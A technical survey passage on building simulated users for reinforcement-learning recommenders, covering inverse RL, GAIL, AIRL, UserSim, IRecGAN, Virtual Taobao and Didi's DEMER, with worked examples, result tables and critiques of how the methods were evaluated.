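If the training is equivalent to cloning, the word "intention" adds nothing to click prediction, because anyone can take the logarithms of a model's click probabilities and call them rewards. But the form that Chen and colleagues impose on the reward is useful. An item's score depends only on its features and the user's state, so the model can score the same item on a page that no one has seen, alongside different items. The state also changes after a click, so an item can be attractive early in a visit and unattractive later. A click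 model could have both properties without mentioning rewards.

The equivalence holds only for the entropy term. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with a squared penalty on data from the review site Yelp, the model's first choice was right 76.1% of the time, averaged over three splits of the data, compared with 73.0% with entropy. But the squared penalty also changes how the simulated user chooses, since it can give a weak option a probability of exactly zero. That alone may explain the improvement, so the result is not clear evidence that the game helps.

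### What the choice rule assumes

Suppose η is 1 and a page offers trail shoes with a reward of 2, road shoes with a reward of 1, and the option of not clicking, with a reward of 0. The exponentials in the softmax are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the choice probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the trail shoes sell out, the same rewards give probabilities of 0.73 for the road shoes and 0.27 for no click. A simulator that copied the road shoes' old click rate would still predict 0.24.

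Now suppose the page lists the trail shoes twice. The softmax treats each listing as a separate option, so the chance of a click on either trail listing rises from 0.67 to 0.80, and the chance of a click on the road shoes falls from 0.24 to 0.15. This is implausible, because a shopper who prefers the road shoes has no reason to change her mind when the trail shoes are listed again.

The softmax keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two options fixed, whatever else is on the page. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and a recommender can exploit it during training. If a page has one listing for the trail shoes, the simulated user clicks on it with probability 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. With ten listings, the probability of a click rises to 0.99. Ten nearly identical shoes have the same effect, because the model scores each one separately. KuaiSim's penalty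 for similar items on a page counteracts this error.

The reward can account for repetition across pages because the user's state includes earlier clicks. But the phone-charger problem remains if nobody in the log saw chargers again after choosing one.

### Predictions on six datasets

Chen and colleagues compared their user model with established prediction methods on six datasets, testing each on users it had not been trained on. The table gives the percentage of pages on which the user chose the item the model ranked first. The first two columns of figures are for related models without a user history, one of which scores each item separately while the other scores it relative to the others on the page. The last column gives the best result from any rival method.

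| Dataset | Items scored separately | Items compete | Chen and colleagues | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 61.5 | 65.7 | 67.4 | 66.7 |
| Last.fm (music) | 7.6 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 21.4 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 62.7 | 73.2 | 73.0 | 73.2 |
| Taobao (shopping) | 34.0 | 34.9 | 35.9 | 35.7 |
| YooChoose (shopping) | 51.9 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 61.3 |
| Ant Financial (news) | 37.5 | 37.7 | 42.1 | 41.9 |

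By this measure, Chen and colleagues' model has a clear lead only on Last.fm, although they describe it as significantly better than the alternatives. On MovieLens, its advantage over XGBoost, a general-purpose method that combines many decision trees, is smaller than the margin of error. On YooChoose, it is almost nine percentage points behind a neural network that models interactions between features. Allowing two guesses per page helps it on Yelp, where a simpler version of the model reached 92.5% and the best rival 88.1%.

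The table gives some idea of what the user's changing state contributes. Chen and colleagues' model has higher precision than the competing-items model by 8.6 points on Last.fm and 4.4 on the news data, with little difference on most of the other datasets. The two models differ in more than their use of history, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. Still, the adversarial game is unlikely to explain the gains, because with entropy it reduces to ordinary fitting.

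Another difficulty is that some of the pages were partly invented, because none of the public datasets recorded what else a person could have chosen. Chen and colleagues filled in the alternatives with films released in the month before the user's rating for MovieLens, songs with nearby timestamps for Last.fm, and nearby businesses for Yelp. Many users probably never considered these alternatives. The news data, from the Chinese company Ant Financial, included the articles that readers had seen. It is therefore the fairest test of how well a model predicts choices from a page, and on this data the model and XGBoost performed almost equally well.

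### Training a recommender on the inferred reward

Chen and colleagues predicted clicks as a step towards training a recommender. They assumed that the recommender's reward is the same as the user's, and used the inferred reward function as the recommender's goal. For comparison, they trained a recommender of the same design with a reward of 1 for a click and −1 for no click.

Chen and colleagues could not run a live trial, so they fitted a separate user model to 1,000 readers of the Ant Financial news service and used it in place of real people. The recommenders learned from a different set of 2,500 readers. On the smaller of two page sizes, the recommender trained with the inferred reward got clicks on 74% of pages, compared with 68% for the one trained with the plain score. On pages of five articles, the figures were 77% and 78%. With margins of about three points, the inferred reward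 helped on the smaller pages and made no visible difference on the larger ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that a graded score may guide the learning better than a yes-or-no signal. In that case, the improvement would be weak evidence that the function had captured what readers wanted.

Both recommenders did better than one that picked articles using the competing-items model, which got clicks on 62% and 65% of pages. But the test favoured them because the simulated readers used to evaluate them also had a learned reward, and so resembled Chen and colleagues' user model, which the recommenders had trained on. If both user models wrongly predict that ten similar articles attract more clicks than one, a recommender gains by exploiting the error and the test cannot detect it.

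The same objection applies to the most practical result. A recommender trained on the user model got a high click rate from the test readers almost at once, while one without this training needed around 100,000 interactions to catch up. A live service could therefore make far fewer bad recommendations, as long as the simulated readers resemble real ones.

### A user who plans ahead

The user in Chen and colleagues' model considers only the current page. Real shoppers may pass over a decent pair of shoes because they expect to find a better one. Suppose the decent pair is worth 1, the next page has a pair worth 2, and the shopper discounts the next page by a factor of 0.9. Turning the page is then worth 1.8, and the softmax gives it a probability of 0.69. A one-step model can reproduce that probability only if turning the page is rewarding in itself, with a reward 0.8 higher than the decent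 pair's.

If a new recommender puts its best items first, the two models' predictions differ. When the pair on the next page is worth only 0.5, turning the page is worth 0.45, and a shopper who knows this and plans ahead will turn it with probability 0.37. The one-step model still predicts 0.69. Planning allows a simulated user to adapt in the way Pietquin and Hastie had in mind.

Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, built a method around users of this kind. They define a system's quality as the highest expected total reward a user can get from it, and look for the system with the highest quality. Pietquin (2013), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for interactive systems*, had already discussed using IRL to help users and dialogue systems adapt to each other.

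The method first infers the users' reward from their trajectories and computes how a user with that reward would behave in the current system. It then treats the system as the agent that chooses what happens next and the simulated user as its environment, and trains the system by reinforcement learning to increase the user's total reward. Users try the redesigned system and adapt to it, and the method infers their reward again from the new trajectories. The cycle repeats until neither the users' behaviour nor the system changes.

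Li and colleagues tested this on 40 randomly generated systems. Each had four possible actions and 64 situations, a quarter of which gave the user a reward of 1. They varied how many situations could follow a given action, which determines how much freedom the system has. The table shows the users' expected total reward before and after optimisation when the users behaved optimally. In the last column, the optimiser knew the true reward instead of inferring it.

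| Situations that can follow an action | Original system | Optimised with inferred reward | Optimised with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.92 | 3.86 | 4.08 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 4.04 | 4.21 |
| 32 | 1.50 | 2.45 | 4.21 |

In the two more constrained settings, the inferred reward was nearly as useful as the true one. The totals rose to 3.71 and 3.41 even when 60% of the trajectories came from users who favoured the actions an optimal user would be least likely to take. With 32 possible next situations, inference captured only about a third of the available improvement. Li and colleagues explain that as such a system improves, its users' trajectories increasingly pass through the same few situations, so the next round has less information about the reward. A recommender that steers everyone towards popular items could make its logs less informative in the same way.

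These experiments also favoured IRL because the simulated users chose their actions by a version of the maximum-entropy rule that the method assumes, and they all shared one reward function. In a second set of simulations, Li and colleagues replaced the table of 64 situations with neural networks and inferred the reward with an adversarial form of IRL. The systems still improved, but by less when the true reward was random, and some got worse after the first round.

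Planning also requires an assumption about what users know. The shopper in the example turned fewer pages because she knew the next page had become worse, but nobody knows that on the first day of a new recommender. Li and colleagues assume that users adjust to each redesign and eventually behave optimally, and they recommend gradual changes to make this easier. A simulator of the first few weeks would need to model how users learn what the new recommender does, and logs from the old one contain little evidence about that.

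## How does adversarial imitation build a simulated user?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) produces a reward function, but a simulator needs a policy. Getting a policy from a reward function takes reinforcement learning, and older IRL algorithms repeat that computation every time they adjust the reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned the need to infer a reward first when the goal is only to imitate behaviour. Their method, GAIL, trains a policy directly by comparing whole trajectories it generates with real ones. They tested it on simulated robots, but it applies equally to a simulated shopper whose environment is a recommender.

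### From a reward to a match in behaviour

GAIL works with the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy meets each situation and takes each action in it:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s).

Suppose half of all shoppers reach a third page of running shoes without clicking, and 40% of those who get there leave. Without discounting, the occupancy of "leave on the third page" is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 per visit. Behaviour cloning fits only the 0.4, while the occupancy measure also includes the 0.5, which depends on what shoppers did on the first two pages.

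A policy's expected total reward is the sum of ρ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all pairs of situation and action. IRL looks for a reward function under which real users do better than any other policy would. Ho and Ermon wrote this as a contest between a reward function r and a simulated user's policy π. With their costs turned into rewards, it is

max over r, min over π of Σ [ρ_real(s, a) − ρ_sim(s, a)] r(s, a) − H(π) − ψ(r).

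H(π) is the entropy of the simulated user's choices, and ψ(r) is a penalty that discourages extreme reward functions.

Without the penalty, and with the simulated user's policy held fixed, any mismatch with real users lets the expression grow without limit. If real users leave on the third page more often than the simulated one, a larger and larger reward for leaving there has this effect. If they leave less often, a more and more negative reward does the same. Only a policy that matches the real users on every pair prevents this. Ho and Ermon proved that running IRL and then reinforcement learning leads to the same policy. The two-step procedure therefore amounts to matching occupancy measures, and the reward function is a means of enforcing the match.

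Adversarial imitation extends the maximum-entropy method, in which fitting stops when the average features of simulated visits equal those of the logged visits. If every pair of situation and action has its own feature, these averages are the occupancy measure.

An exact match would be a poor goal in practice. A log is finite, and most of the possible pairs in a large shop never appear in it, so an exact match would forbid the simulated user from ever doing anything that the log happens to lack. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty ψ that softens the requirement. With this penalty, the search for a reward function turns into the training of a classifier, the discriminator D, on the objective

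max over D of E_sim[log D(s, a)] + E_real[log(1 − D(s, a))].

E_sim and E_real are averages over simulated and real behaviour, and D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the simulated user. The discriminator is usually a neural network, though some recent simulators use a language model instead. The highest value the discriminator can reach measures how far apart the two occupancy measures are and, apart from a constant, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. Training then changes the simulated user's policy to reduce that value.

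### The training loop

GAIL never solves a complete reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward. It alternates small updates to the discriminator and the policy:

1. Take trajectories of real users from the log, and set up one neural network for the simulated user's policy and another for the discriminator.
2. Run the simulated user against the recommender and record its trajectories.
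3. Adjust the discriminator so that D rises on simulated pairs and falls on real ones.
4. Give each simulated pair the reward −log D, and add up the rewards that follow each action.
5. Adjust the policy to make actions with high totals more likely, keeping the change small because the estimates are noisy.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the discriminator can no longer separate the two kinds of behaviour.

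If the discriminator sees equal amounts of real and simulated behaviour, its best output for a pair is the pair's simulated share divided by the sum of its simulated and real shares. Suppose that after step 2 the simulated shopper turns past the third page too often and leaves there too rarely:

| Situation and action | Simulated share | Real share | D | Reward, −log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third page, turn the page | 30% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.29 |
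| Third page, leave | 5% | 15% | 0.25 | 1.39 |

Leaving gets almost five times the reward of turning the page, so the policy update makes leaving more likely. Suppose the simulated shares are now 20% for turning the page and 10% for leaving. In the next round, D is 0.67 for turning the page and 0.40 for leaving, and the rewards are 0.41 and 0.92. The gap between the rewards has narrowed, and it closes when the simulated shares match the real ones.

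Because step 4 adds up later rewards, GAIL can also correct the errors that accumulate in a cloned simulator. The simulated shopper who clicks on a tent while looking for running shoes ends up in situations that real shoppers rarely reach. The discriminator might give these a D of 0.95, for a reward of only 0.05 per step. Three such steps earn 0.15, whereas three steps where simulated and real behaviour match earn 2.08. Training therefore makes the click on the tent less likely.

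The reward −log D is always positive, so a simulated shopper who can end a visit earns more by staying. Even at a perfect match, ten steps earn 6.9 and five steps earn 3.5, which may push simulated visits towards the wrong length. This problem does not arise in Ho and Ermon's theory, which assumes trajectories that never end. Chen, Yao and colleagues point out in *Generative Inverse Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Recommendation* that rewards with a fixed sign encourage a program either to prolong an episode or to cut it short. They instead use the logarithm of the odds, which in the notation above is log((1 − D)/D). This gives −1.10 for turning the page, 1.10 for leaving, and 0 for everything at a perfect match.

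### How well it imitates, and what it needs

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure walk. They trained the demonstrator policies with a known reward. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, however few demonstrations it had. On the humanoid task, it equalled the demonstrator at every dataset size, while cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, Reacher.

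GAIL's advantage depends on access to the environment. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL needed about as many interactions with the environment as their demonstrators had needed to learn from the true reward. To speed up training, they suggest starting from a policy learned by behavioural cloning, which requires no interaction.

For a simulated shopper, the environment is the recommender that produced the log. A company that still has that recommender can run it as often as it likes without affecting real customers. A researcher with only a public dataset has to build a substitute for the recommender, or learn models of the shopper and recommender together using an extension of adversarial imitation such as *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018).

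### The match holds only under the old recommender

An occupancy measure determines the policy behind it. To recover the probability of an action in a situation, divide the occupancy of that pair by the total occupancy of the situation:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available there. For leaving on the third page this gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, the figure that cloning fits. With unlimited data and perfect training, GAIL and cloning would therefore arrive at the same simulated user wherever real users had been. They differ in the errors they make when neither can fit the data exactly.

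In a situation that no real user reached, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so a perfect match doesn't determine what the simulated user should do there. Of the two shoppers who left after three pages of running shoes, one wanted a waterproof pair and the other was just passing time. If the old recommender never showed waterproof shoes, simulated versions of the two have identical occupancy measures. The discriminator outputs 0.5 for both, so GAIL doesn't favour either, although they would respond differently to a page of waterproof shoes.

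GAIL thus deals with one of the two main weaknesses of a cloned simulator, because it trains the simulated user on the histories that the simulated user's own actions produce. However, the training still covers only pages that the old recommender chooses. A neural network may respond sensibly to new pages that resemble old ones, but matching users' behaviour under one recommender does not by itself guarantee a match under another.

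GAIL also does not leave behind a reward function that could help. When simulated behaviour matches real behaviour perfectly, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair, and every pair earns the same reward of 0.69. The final discriminator therefore does not distinguish a shopper who wants waterproof shoes from one who wants nothing. For this reason, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not classify GAIL as a full IRL method.

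### Recovering a reward with adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward survives the training. Their method, AIRL, builds the simulated user's own action probability into the formula:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)].

Here D is the probability that a pair is real, the reverse of GAIL's convention, and training adjusts only the function f. When the match is perfect, D is still 0.5 everywhere, which now requires exp(f) to equal π(a | s). If shoppers click with probability 0.6 in some situation, f settles at log 0.6, or about −0.51.

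This version of f is only the logarithm of an action probability, so it is no more informative than a clone. Fu and colleagues show that it mixes what the demonstrator wants with how the training environment works. For example, when the shopper passes over a decent pair of shoes in the hope of a better one, a reward for the better pair and a reward for turning the page fit the logged behaviour equally well. Only the reward for the better pair carries over to a recommender that orders its items differently.

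More generally, one can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to any reward, where s′ is the next situation and Φ is any function of the situation, without changing which policy is best. AIRL therefore splits f into parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is the reward for being in a situation, and h estimates the value of everything that can follow from it. In the example, g would give the reward for seeing the better pair, and the terms in h would account for the value of turning the page to reach it. A developer could then discard h and use g to retrain the simulated shopper against a new recommender.

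Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward, apart from a constant, if four conditions hold. The true reward must depend only on the situation, each action must have a predictable result, the environment must link its situations closely enough to separate g from h, and the demonstrator must behave as maximum-entropy IRL assumes. The second condition fails if a shopper cannot predict the next page, and the third may fail if the log covers only a few kinds of page.

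Fu and colleagues' experiments show the problem with GAIL and how far AIRL solves it. They trained policies to make a simulated four-legged robot run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. GAIL's policy had been nearly optimal with four working legs, but with two it did not move the robot forward and scored −58.8. The reward from AIRL captured enough of the goal for a retrained policy to find a new way of moving. The robot turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy retrained on the true reward.

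Restricting the reward to situations can also lower performance. On Half-Cheetah, a running task in which nothing changed between training and testing, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with the restricted one, while GAIL scored 1,643. A developer choosing between these methods for a user simulator would have to decide whether imitating users accurately under the present recommender matters more than a chance of adapting to the next one.

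### A discriminator that predicts feedback

*Simulating User Feedback for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendations* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2019) uses the discriminator, which GAIL discards after training, as the simulated user. The generator in its simulator, RecSimu, later revised as *UserSim* (2021), imitates the old recommender. Given the last 20 items a user saw and the user's responses to them, the generator proposes the item the recommender would have shown next.

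The discriminator receives the history and one item, and assigns probabilities to four outcomes: the item is real and clicked, real and skipped, generated and clicked, or generated and skipped. One part of its training loss teaches it to distinguish real items from generated ones, and the other teaches it to predict the user's response. After training, a developer can give it any item and get the probability of a click.

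UserSim uses the generated items as extra training data. Since no user has responded to them, it gives each one the response that the user gave to the real item in the same position. If the log shows a click on trail shoes and the generator produces road shoes, UserSim trains as if the user had clicked the road shoes. This is reasonable when the items are nearly identical, but wrong if the user cared about the difference. Zhao, Xia and colleagues give these copied responses a weight of 0.3, which worked best in their tests.

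UserSim also differs from GAIL in that every generated item follows a true history from the log. The simulated user never continues from its own earlier responses during training, so training doesn't penalise errors that build up over a visit. The "reward function" is also the recommender's rather than the user's. The 2019 paper says the simulator should reproduce the reward that the recommender receives, which depends only on whether the user skipped, clicked or bought.

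Zhao, Xia and colleagues tested UserSim on almost 98 million responses from the Chinese retailer JD.com, training on the first 70% of each user's sequence and predicting the rest. It predicted clicks better than seven alternatives, including Virtual Taobao. Two of the seven, RecSim and RecoGym, are hand-written, so beating them means little. More usefully, UserSim also did better than a version without the generator and another without adversarial training, so both parts contributed to its accuracy on items the old recommender had chosen.

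They then trained one recommender on UserSim and another of the same design directly on the logs. The two earned similar average rewards on held-out logs, which Zhao, Xia and colleagues take as evidence that the simulator mimics real users effectively. But this similarity does not show that the simulator can predict anything missing from the logs it was trained on. Its demonstrated advantage is practical, since some reinforcement learning algorithms cannot learn from a fixed log and need an environment that responds.

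### A discriminator that discounts doubtful rewards

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation* (Bai, Guan and Wang, 2019) describes IRecGAN, a system that trains a user model and a recommender together. The recommender proposes ten items, the user model picks one and may buy it, and the exchange continues until the user model ends it. A discriminator then estimates the probability that the whole sequence is real. To score an unfinished sequence, the system simulates several endings and averages their scores.

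IRecGAN uses this score to train the user model and the recommender to generate realistic sequences, and to shrink the rewards from simulated purchases. If the discriminator gives a sequence a 0.2 probability of being real, each purchase in it counts as 0.2 of a purchase when the recommender learns. The recommender also learns from logged purchases, which count in full. The discount discourages model exploitation because the recommender gains little reward from purchases that occur only in implausible visits.

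However, the discriminator cannot tell whether a sequence looks unrealistic because the simulated user behaved oddly or because the recommender did something new. If the log contains no pages of waterproof shoes, a perfectly trained discriminator gives any sequence with such a page a score of zero, and a purchase from that page is given no weight even if real shoppers would have made it. The discount therefore keeps the recommender close to the old one, which is safe but limits how much it can improve.

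Bai and colleagues tested IRecGAN in an artificial environment with 50 items, using logs from several recommenders. It earned the highest average reward in three of four set-ups. They then used shopping data from a 2016 competition to test how well each model reordered the lists that real users had seen. The table gives each model's precision, in per cent, for the first position and the top ten, with clicked items counted as relevant.

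| Model | First position | Top ten |
|---|---|---|
| User model, trained on logs | 8.20 | 32.89 |
| User model, with adversarial training | 8.55 | 33.42 |
| Recommender, trained on logs | 6.25 | 33.28 |
| Recommender, trained on logs and simulated users | 6.44 | 34.12 |
| IRecGAN | 6.79 | 35.06 |

Simulated users raised the recommender's top-ten score by 0.84 points, and the discriminator added another 0.94. Both gains are somewhat larger than the margins of error, which range from about 0.5 to 0.7 points. For the first position, both user models did better than IRecGAN, but adversarial training improved the user model itself by only 0.35 points there, well within the 0.6-point margin of error.

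The data also contained little for whole-trajectory training to learn from, because the average visit had fewer than three steps. Bai and colleagues assumed that a user always clicks on exactly one item per page and that the other items have no effect on later behaviour, so their model cannot represent a shopper who leaves a disappointing page without clicking.

### Imitation that trains the recommender

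Some studies use adversarial imitation to train the recommender instead of the simulated user. The demonstrations are then recommendations, and the trained policy chooses items. Such a system may still need a simulated user for training, but the imitation does not make that user more realistic.

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2020) built a recommender of this kind, called InvRec. They say it infers a reward function from users' behaviour, which would spare developers from writing one by hand. However, the demonstrations came from another recommender, which they had trained by ordinary reinforcement learning inside Virtual Taobao, using the simulator's own reward. InvRec was supposed to make that kind of reward unnecessary. The longer version of the paper also adds users' clicks to InvRec's reward.

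In Virtual Taobao, InvRec reached a click rate of 0.64 and generally did better than four existing methods. Chen, Yao and colleagues also tested it in RecSim and RecoGym, where its results were similar to those of the other methods. They suggest that these two environments are too small for a demonstrator to help much. All the tests used simulated users, so they do not show whether InvRec would please real shoppers. They were also not designed to test whether the simulated shoppers were accurate.

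A more recent system, IL-Rec, learns by imitating a language model. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Static LLM Policies*, had the language model recommend computer games and books, then trained a smaller recommender on these demonstrations to avoid the delay of calling the language model for every recommendation. Because some of the demonstrations are poor, IL-Rec gives more weight to those that lead to high predicted ratings and those that the discriminator scores as typical of the language model. The recommender also learns directly from the predicted ratings, which come from a conventional model fitted to logs.

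The smaller recommender, IL-Rec, did better than BiLLP, the best earlier system that used a language model to recommend directly. Its total reward per visit was 78.5 against 69.2 for games and 48.2 against 42.4 for books. Its average reward per recommendation was slightly lower for both, so the gain came from longer visits, which lasted 17.5 steps against 15.4 for games and 11.1 against 9.4 for books. But simulated users left according to a hand-made rule, after receiving four items from the same category within a set number of recommendations or after 100 steps. The longer visits therefore show that IL-Rec was better at avoiding repeated categories, but don't show whether a person would have wanted to stay.

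## Have recommenders trained this way worked on real people?

Researchers usually test a recommender trained on simulated users by running it on more simulated users. Two early projects tested theirs on real people, one on Taobao shoppers in 2018 and the other on drivers for the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing in 2019. Both projects built their simulators by adversarial imitation, and both recommenders did better than those they were compared with. But neither trial included a recommender trained in a simulator built by behavioural cloning, a simpler method, so it is hard to say how much adversarial imitation contributed.

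### Building Virtual Taobao

A simulated shop needs customers as well as responses. Shi and colleagues generated customers, each with a profile and a search request, using a generative adversarial network. An ordinary network of this kind tended to produce the most common sorts of customer, and a recommender trained on them would get little practice with anyone else. Their modified version, GAN-SD (short for "GAN for Simulating Distributions"), trains the generator to maximise the average of

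D(G(z)) + α H(V) − β KL(V ‖ V_real).

Here G(z) is a customer made from random numbers z, and D(G(z)) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that this customer is real. V is the mix of customer types that the generator produces, and V_real is the mix in the data. The entropy H(V) rewards variety. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generated mix is from the real one.

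Shi and colleagues set both α and β to 1. With these values, the last two terms alone would make rare customers too common. For example, if 90% of real customers were of one type and 10% of another, those terms would be highest for a generated mix of 75% and 25%, and only the discriminator would push the mix back towards the real one. In practice, a million generated customers had roughly the right proportions of each search category and each level of purchasing power. The comparison covered each feature separately, so it could not detect unrealistic combinations.

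The customers' responses come from multi-agent adversarial imitation learning (MAIL). As in GAIL, a discriminator rewards simulated customers for behaving like those in the log, but MAIL also trains a model of Taobao's search engine, which chooses the pages. Reinforcement learning adjusts the customer and engine policies to make their interactions resemble real ones. Because the customer's response depends on the page and the page depends on the engine, the two can be treated as one joint policy with a single reward. Shi and colleagues expected separate training to perform poorly because it would have to search a much larger space.

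Shi and colleagues modelled Taobao's existing search engine because training would later change it, and they did not want simulated customers to learn from a fixed engine. Under MAIL, the customers see changing pages as the engine's model improves. But, as in GAIL, the discriminator gives no guidance about pages that real customers never saw.

The data probably did more to solve that problem. Taobao used a random policy to choose pages for a test group of real customers and collected about 400 million records. Random pages cover many more possibilities than a well-tuned engine's pages. They are also unrelated to what each customer wants, which avoids the confusion in the Bing example, where people with a purchase in mind saw stronger advertisements. Few companies have data like this, because collecting it means showing real customers poor recommendations, which simulation is supposed to avoid.

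*Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2020; a report on a student project) criticised Virtual Taobao for representing a recommendation as 27 numbers between −1 and 1 instead of as specific products, and for giving the recommender's actions no effect on the user's next round of actions. Shi and colleagues' definitions partly support the second criticism, because the recommender's state stays the same when the customer turns the page. The recommender therefore cannot take account of what it has already shown, which makes Virtual Taobao a weak test of long-term planning.

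### A penalty for unusual actions

Shi and colleagues found that Virtual Taobao was most accurate for policies similar to the one that generated its data, but such policies offer little improvement over the original. They also found that a powerful learning algorithm could easily produce a policy that did well in the simulator but poorly on the real site, a problem called model exploitation.

One remedy is to penalise a policy for moving away from the old one, but the old policy is often unavailable. Most of the actions in the log, however, had a small norm, which is the length of the list of numbers when treated as a vector. Shi and colleagues therefore penalised actions with a large norm. Their Action Norm Constraint (ANC) changes the reward r to

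r′ = r / (1 + ρ × max(‖a‖ − μ, 0)),

where ‖a‖ is the norm of the action, μ is the norm above which the penalty starts, and ρ sets its strength. They used ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01. An action with a norm of 0.01 or less keeps its full reward, a purchase that follows an action with a norm of 0.51 counts as 0.67 of a purchase, and at 1.01 it counts as half.

They then trained two policies in the same simulator, one with the penalty and one without, and compared them on the real site. The policy with the penalty always sold more goods, with a higher total value. Since the policies differed only in the penalty, this is good evidence that unrestricted training had exploited the simulator's errors. The norm is still a crude measure of how unusual an action is, because an action with a small norm can also be unlike anything in the log.

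### The trial on Taobao's customers

The main live trials measured the proportion of pages that led to a purchase. The recommender trained in Virtual Taobao had a rate of 0.101, about 5% and 3% higher than the rates of 0.096 and 0.098 for two supervised recommenders trained on the same historical data. Shi and colleagues also report a revenue gain of more than 2%. They could run only two recommenders at a time, so the two comparisons come from separate trials, and they give no margins of error for the purchase rates.

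The supervised recommenders were fairly weak baselines. For each kind of customer, the first learned the average of the actions that were followed by a purchase. The second did the same but also moved away from actions that weren't. Neither estimated the chance of a purchase for each possible action and then chose the action with the highest chance. A supervised recommender that did this might have performed as well as the one trained with simulated customers. Shi and colleagues also do not report a comparison with Taobao's usual ranking.

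### Hidden influences on Didi's drivers

The users in the second project were Didi drivers. Every day, Didi recommends a programme intended to help each driver complete more orders, then adjusts it based on the driver's response. Shang, Qin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Environment Reconstruction with Hidden Confounders for Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation* that drivers also respond to things missing from the data, such as special events. Suppose Didi offers generous programmes on the day of a big football match. Drivers complete more orders that day because the streets are full of fans, so the log makes the programmes look more effective than they are. The match is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded influence on both the recommendation and the response.

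Their simulator, DEMER, adds a third, hidden policy to MAIL's two. The platform's policy chooses a programme based on the driver's characteristics and latest response. The hidden policy receives the same information and the chosen programme, and outputs a list of numbers in the same format as a programme. The driver's policy receives all of this and produces the driver's behaviour. Because no log records the hidden policy's output, DEMER trains the hidden and driver policies as a single unit whose inputs and outputs appear in the log. One discriminator scores both the platform's choices and the drivers' responses, and gives each side its own reward.

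Shang and colleagues first tried this in a small artificial world in which a hidden rule lowered the driver's response whenever that response rose above a threshold. DEMER roughly recovered the rule, and its models of the platform and the driver were closer to the truth than MAIL's. The hidden rule depended only on information that the simulator had, whereas nothing in DEMER's input indicates a football match. The hidden policy may make the model of the driver more flexible, but it does not measure this missing cause. It also acts after the platform has chosen a programme, so it cannot represent an event that influenced that choice on the same day.

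### Accurate steps and a wrong trend

Shang and colleagues built four simulators from Didi's historical data. The first cloned the drivers' behaviour, the second used GAIL to learn the drivers' policy with the recorded programmes as a fixed environment, the third used MAIL, and the fourth was DEMER. The table shows how they performed on later data. The first column of figures gives the average log-likelihood of the drivers' real responses, where higher is better. The other columns give the correlation between simulated and real trends, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

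| Simulator | Log-likelihood | Trend in finished orders | Trend in driver income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 18.00 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| GAIL | 17.85 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| MAIL | 14.52 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| DEMER | 21.21 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Cloning predicted individual responses much better than MAIL. A difference of 3.48 in log-likelihood means that, on average, cloning gave the real responses about 32 times the probability density that MAIL did. But cloning's simulated trends were unrelated to the real ones, while MAIL's followed them closely.

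This can happen because the log-likelihood tests single steps and misses errors that build up over a longer run. Suppose a driver completes 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 orders on five successive days. A simulator that predicts the same number as the day before is wrong by only one order a day when it is given the true number for the previous day. If it runs on its own predictions, it starts at 10 and stays there, missing the trend. A second simulator predicts 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. It is wrong by three orders every day, but its correlation with the real trend is 1.

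The second simulator also shows that the correlation ignores errors in the overall level. Shang and colleagues therefore compared the distributions of finished orders as well. Cloning and GAIL were clearly biased when the number of orders was low, and DEMER came closer to the real distribution than MAIL did.

GAIL is an informative comparison because, like MAIL, it learns from whole trajectories. Its simulated drivers trained with logged programmes, which could not change in response to what the drivers did. MAIL's platform could respond, which may explain why MAIL's trends were more realistic. This supports Shi and colleagues' decision to learn the behaviour of both the drivers and the platform, although it is a single comparison on one company's data.

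### The trial in three cities

Shang and colleagues then tested the recommender trained in DEMER on real drivers. In each of three cities, they randomly split the drivers into two equal groups. One group received programmes from the new recommender and the other from Didi's existing one.

| City | Change in finished orders | Change in driver income |
|---|---|---|
| A | +10.73% | +6.16% |
| B | +10.16% | +9.38% |
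| C | +18.47% | +17.84% |
| All three | +11.74% | +8.71% |

These gains are large for a live trial, and they appeared in every city. They may overstate what would happen if every driver switched to the new recommender, because drivers in the two groups worked in the same cities and could compete for the same passengers, so some of the extra orders in one group may have come from the other. Orders rose more than income, so drivers earned about 3% less per order, and Shang and colleagues do not report whether they worked longer hours.

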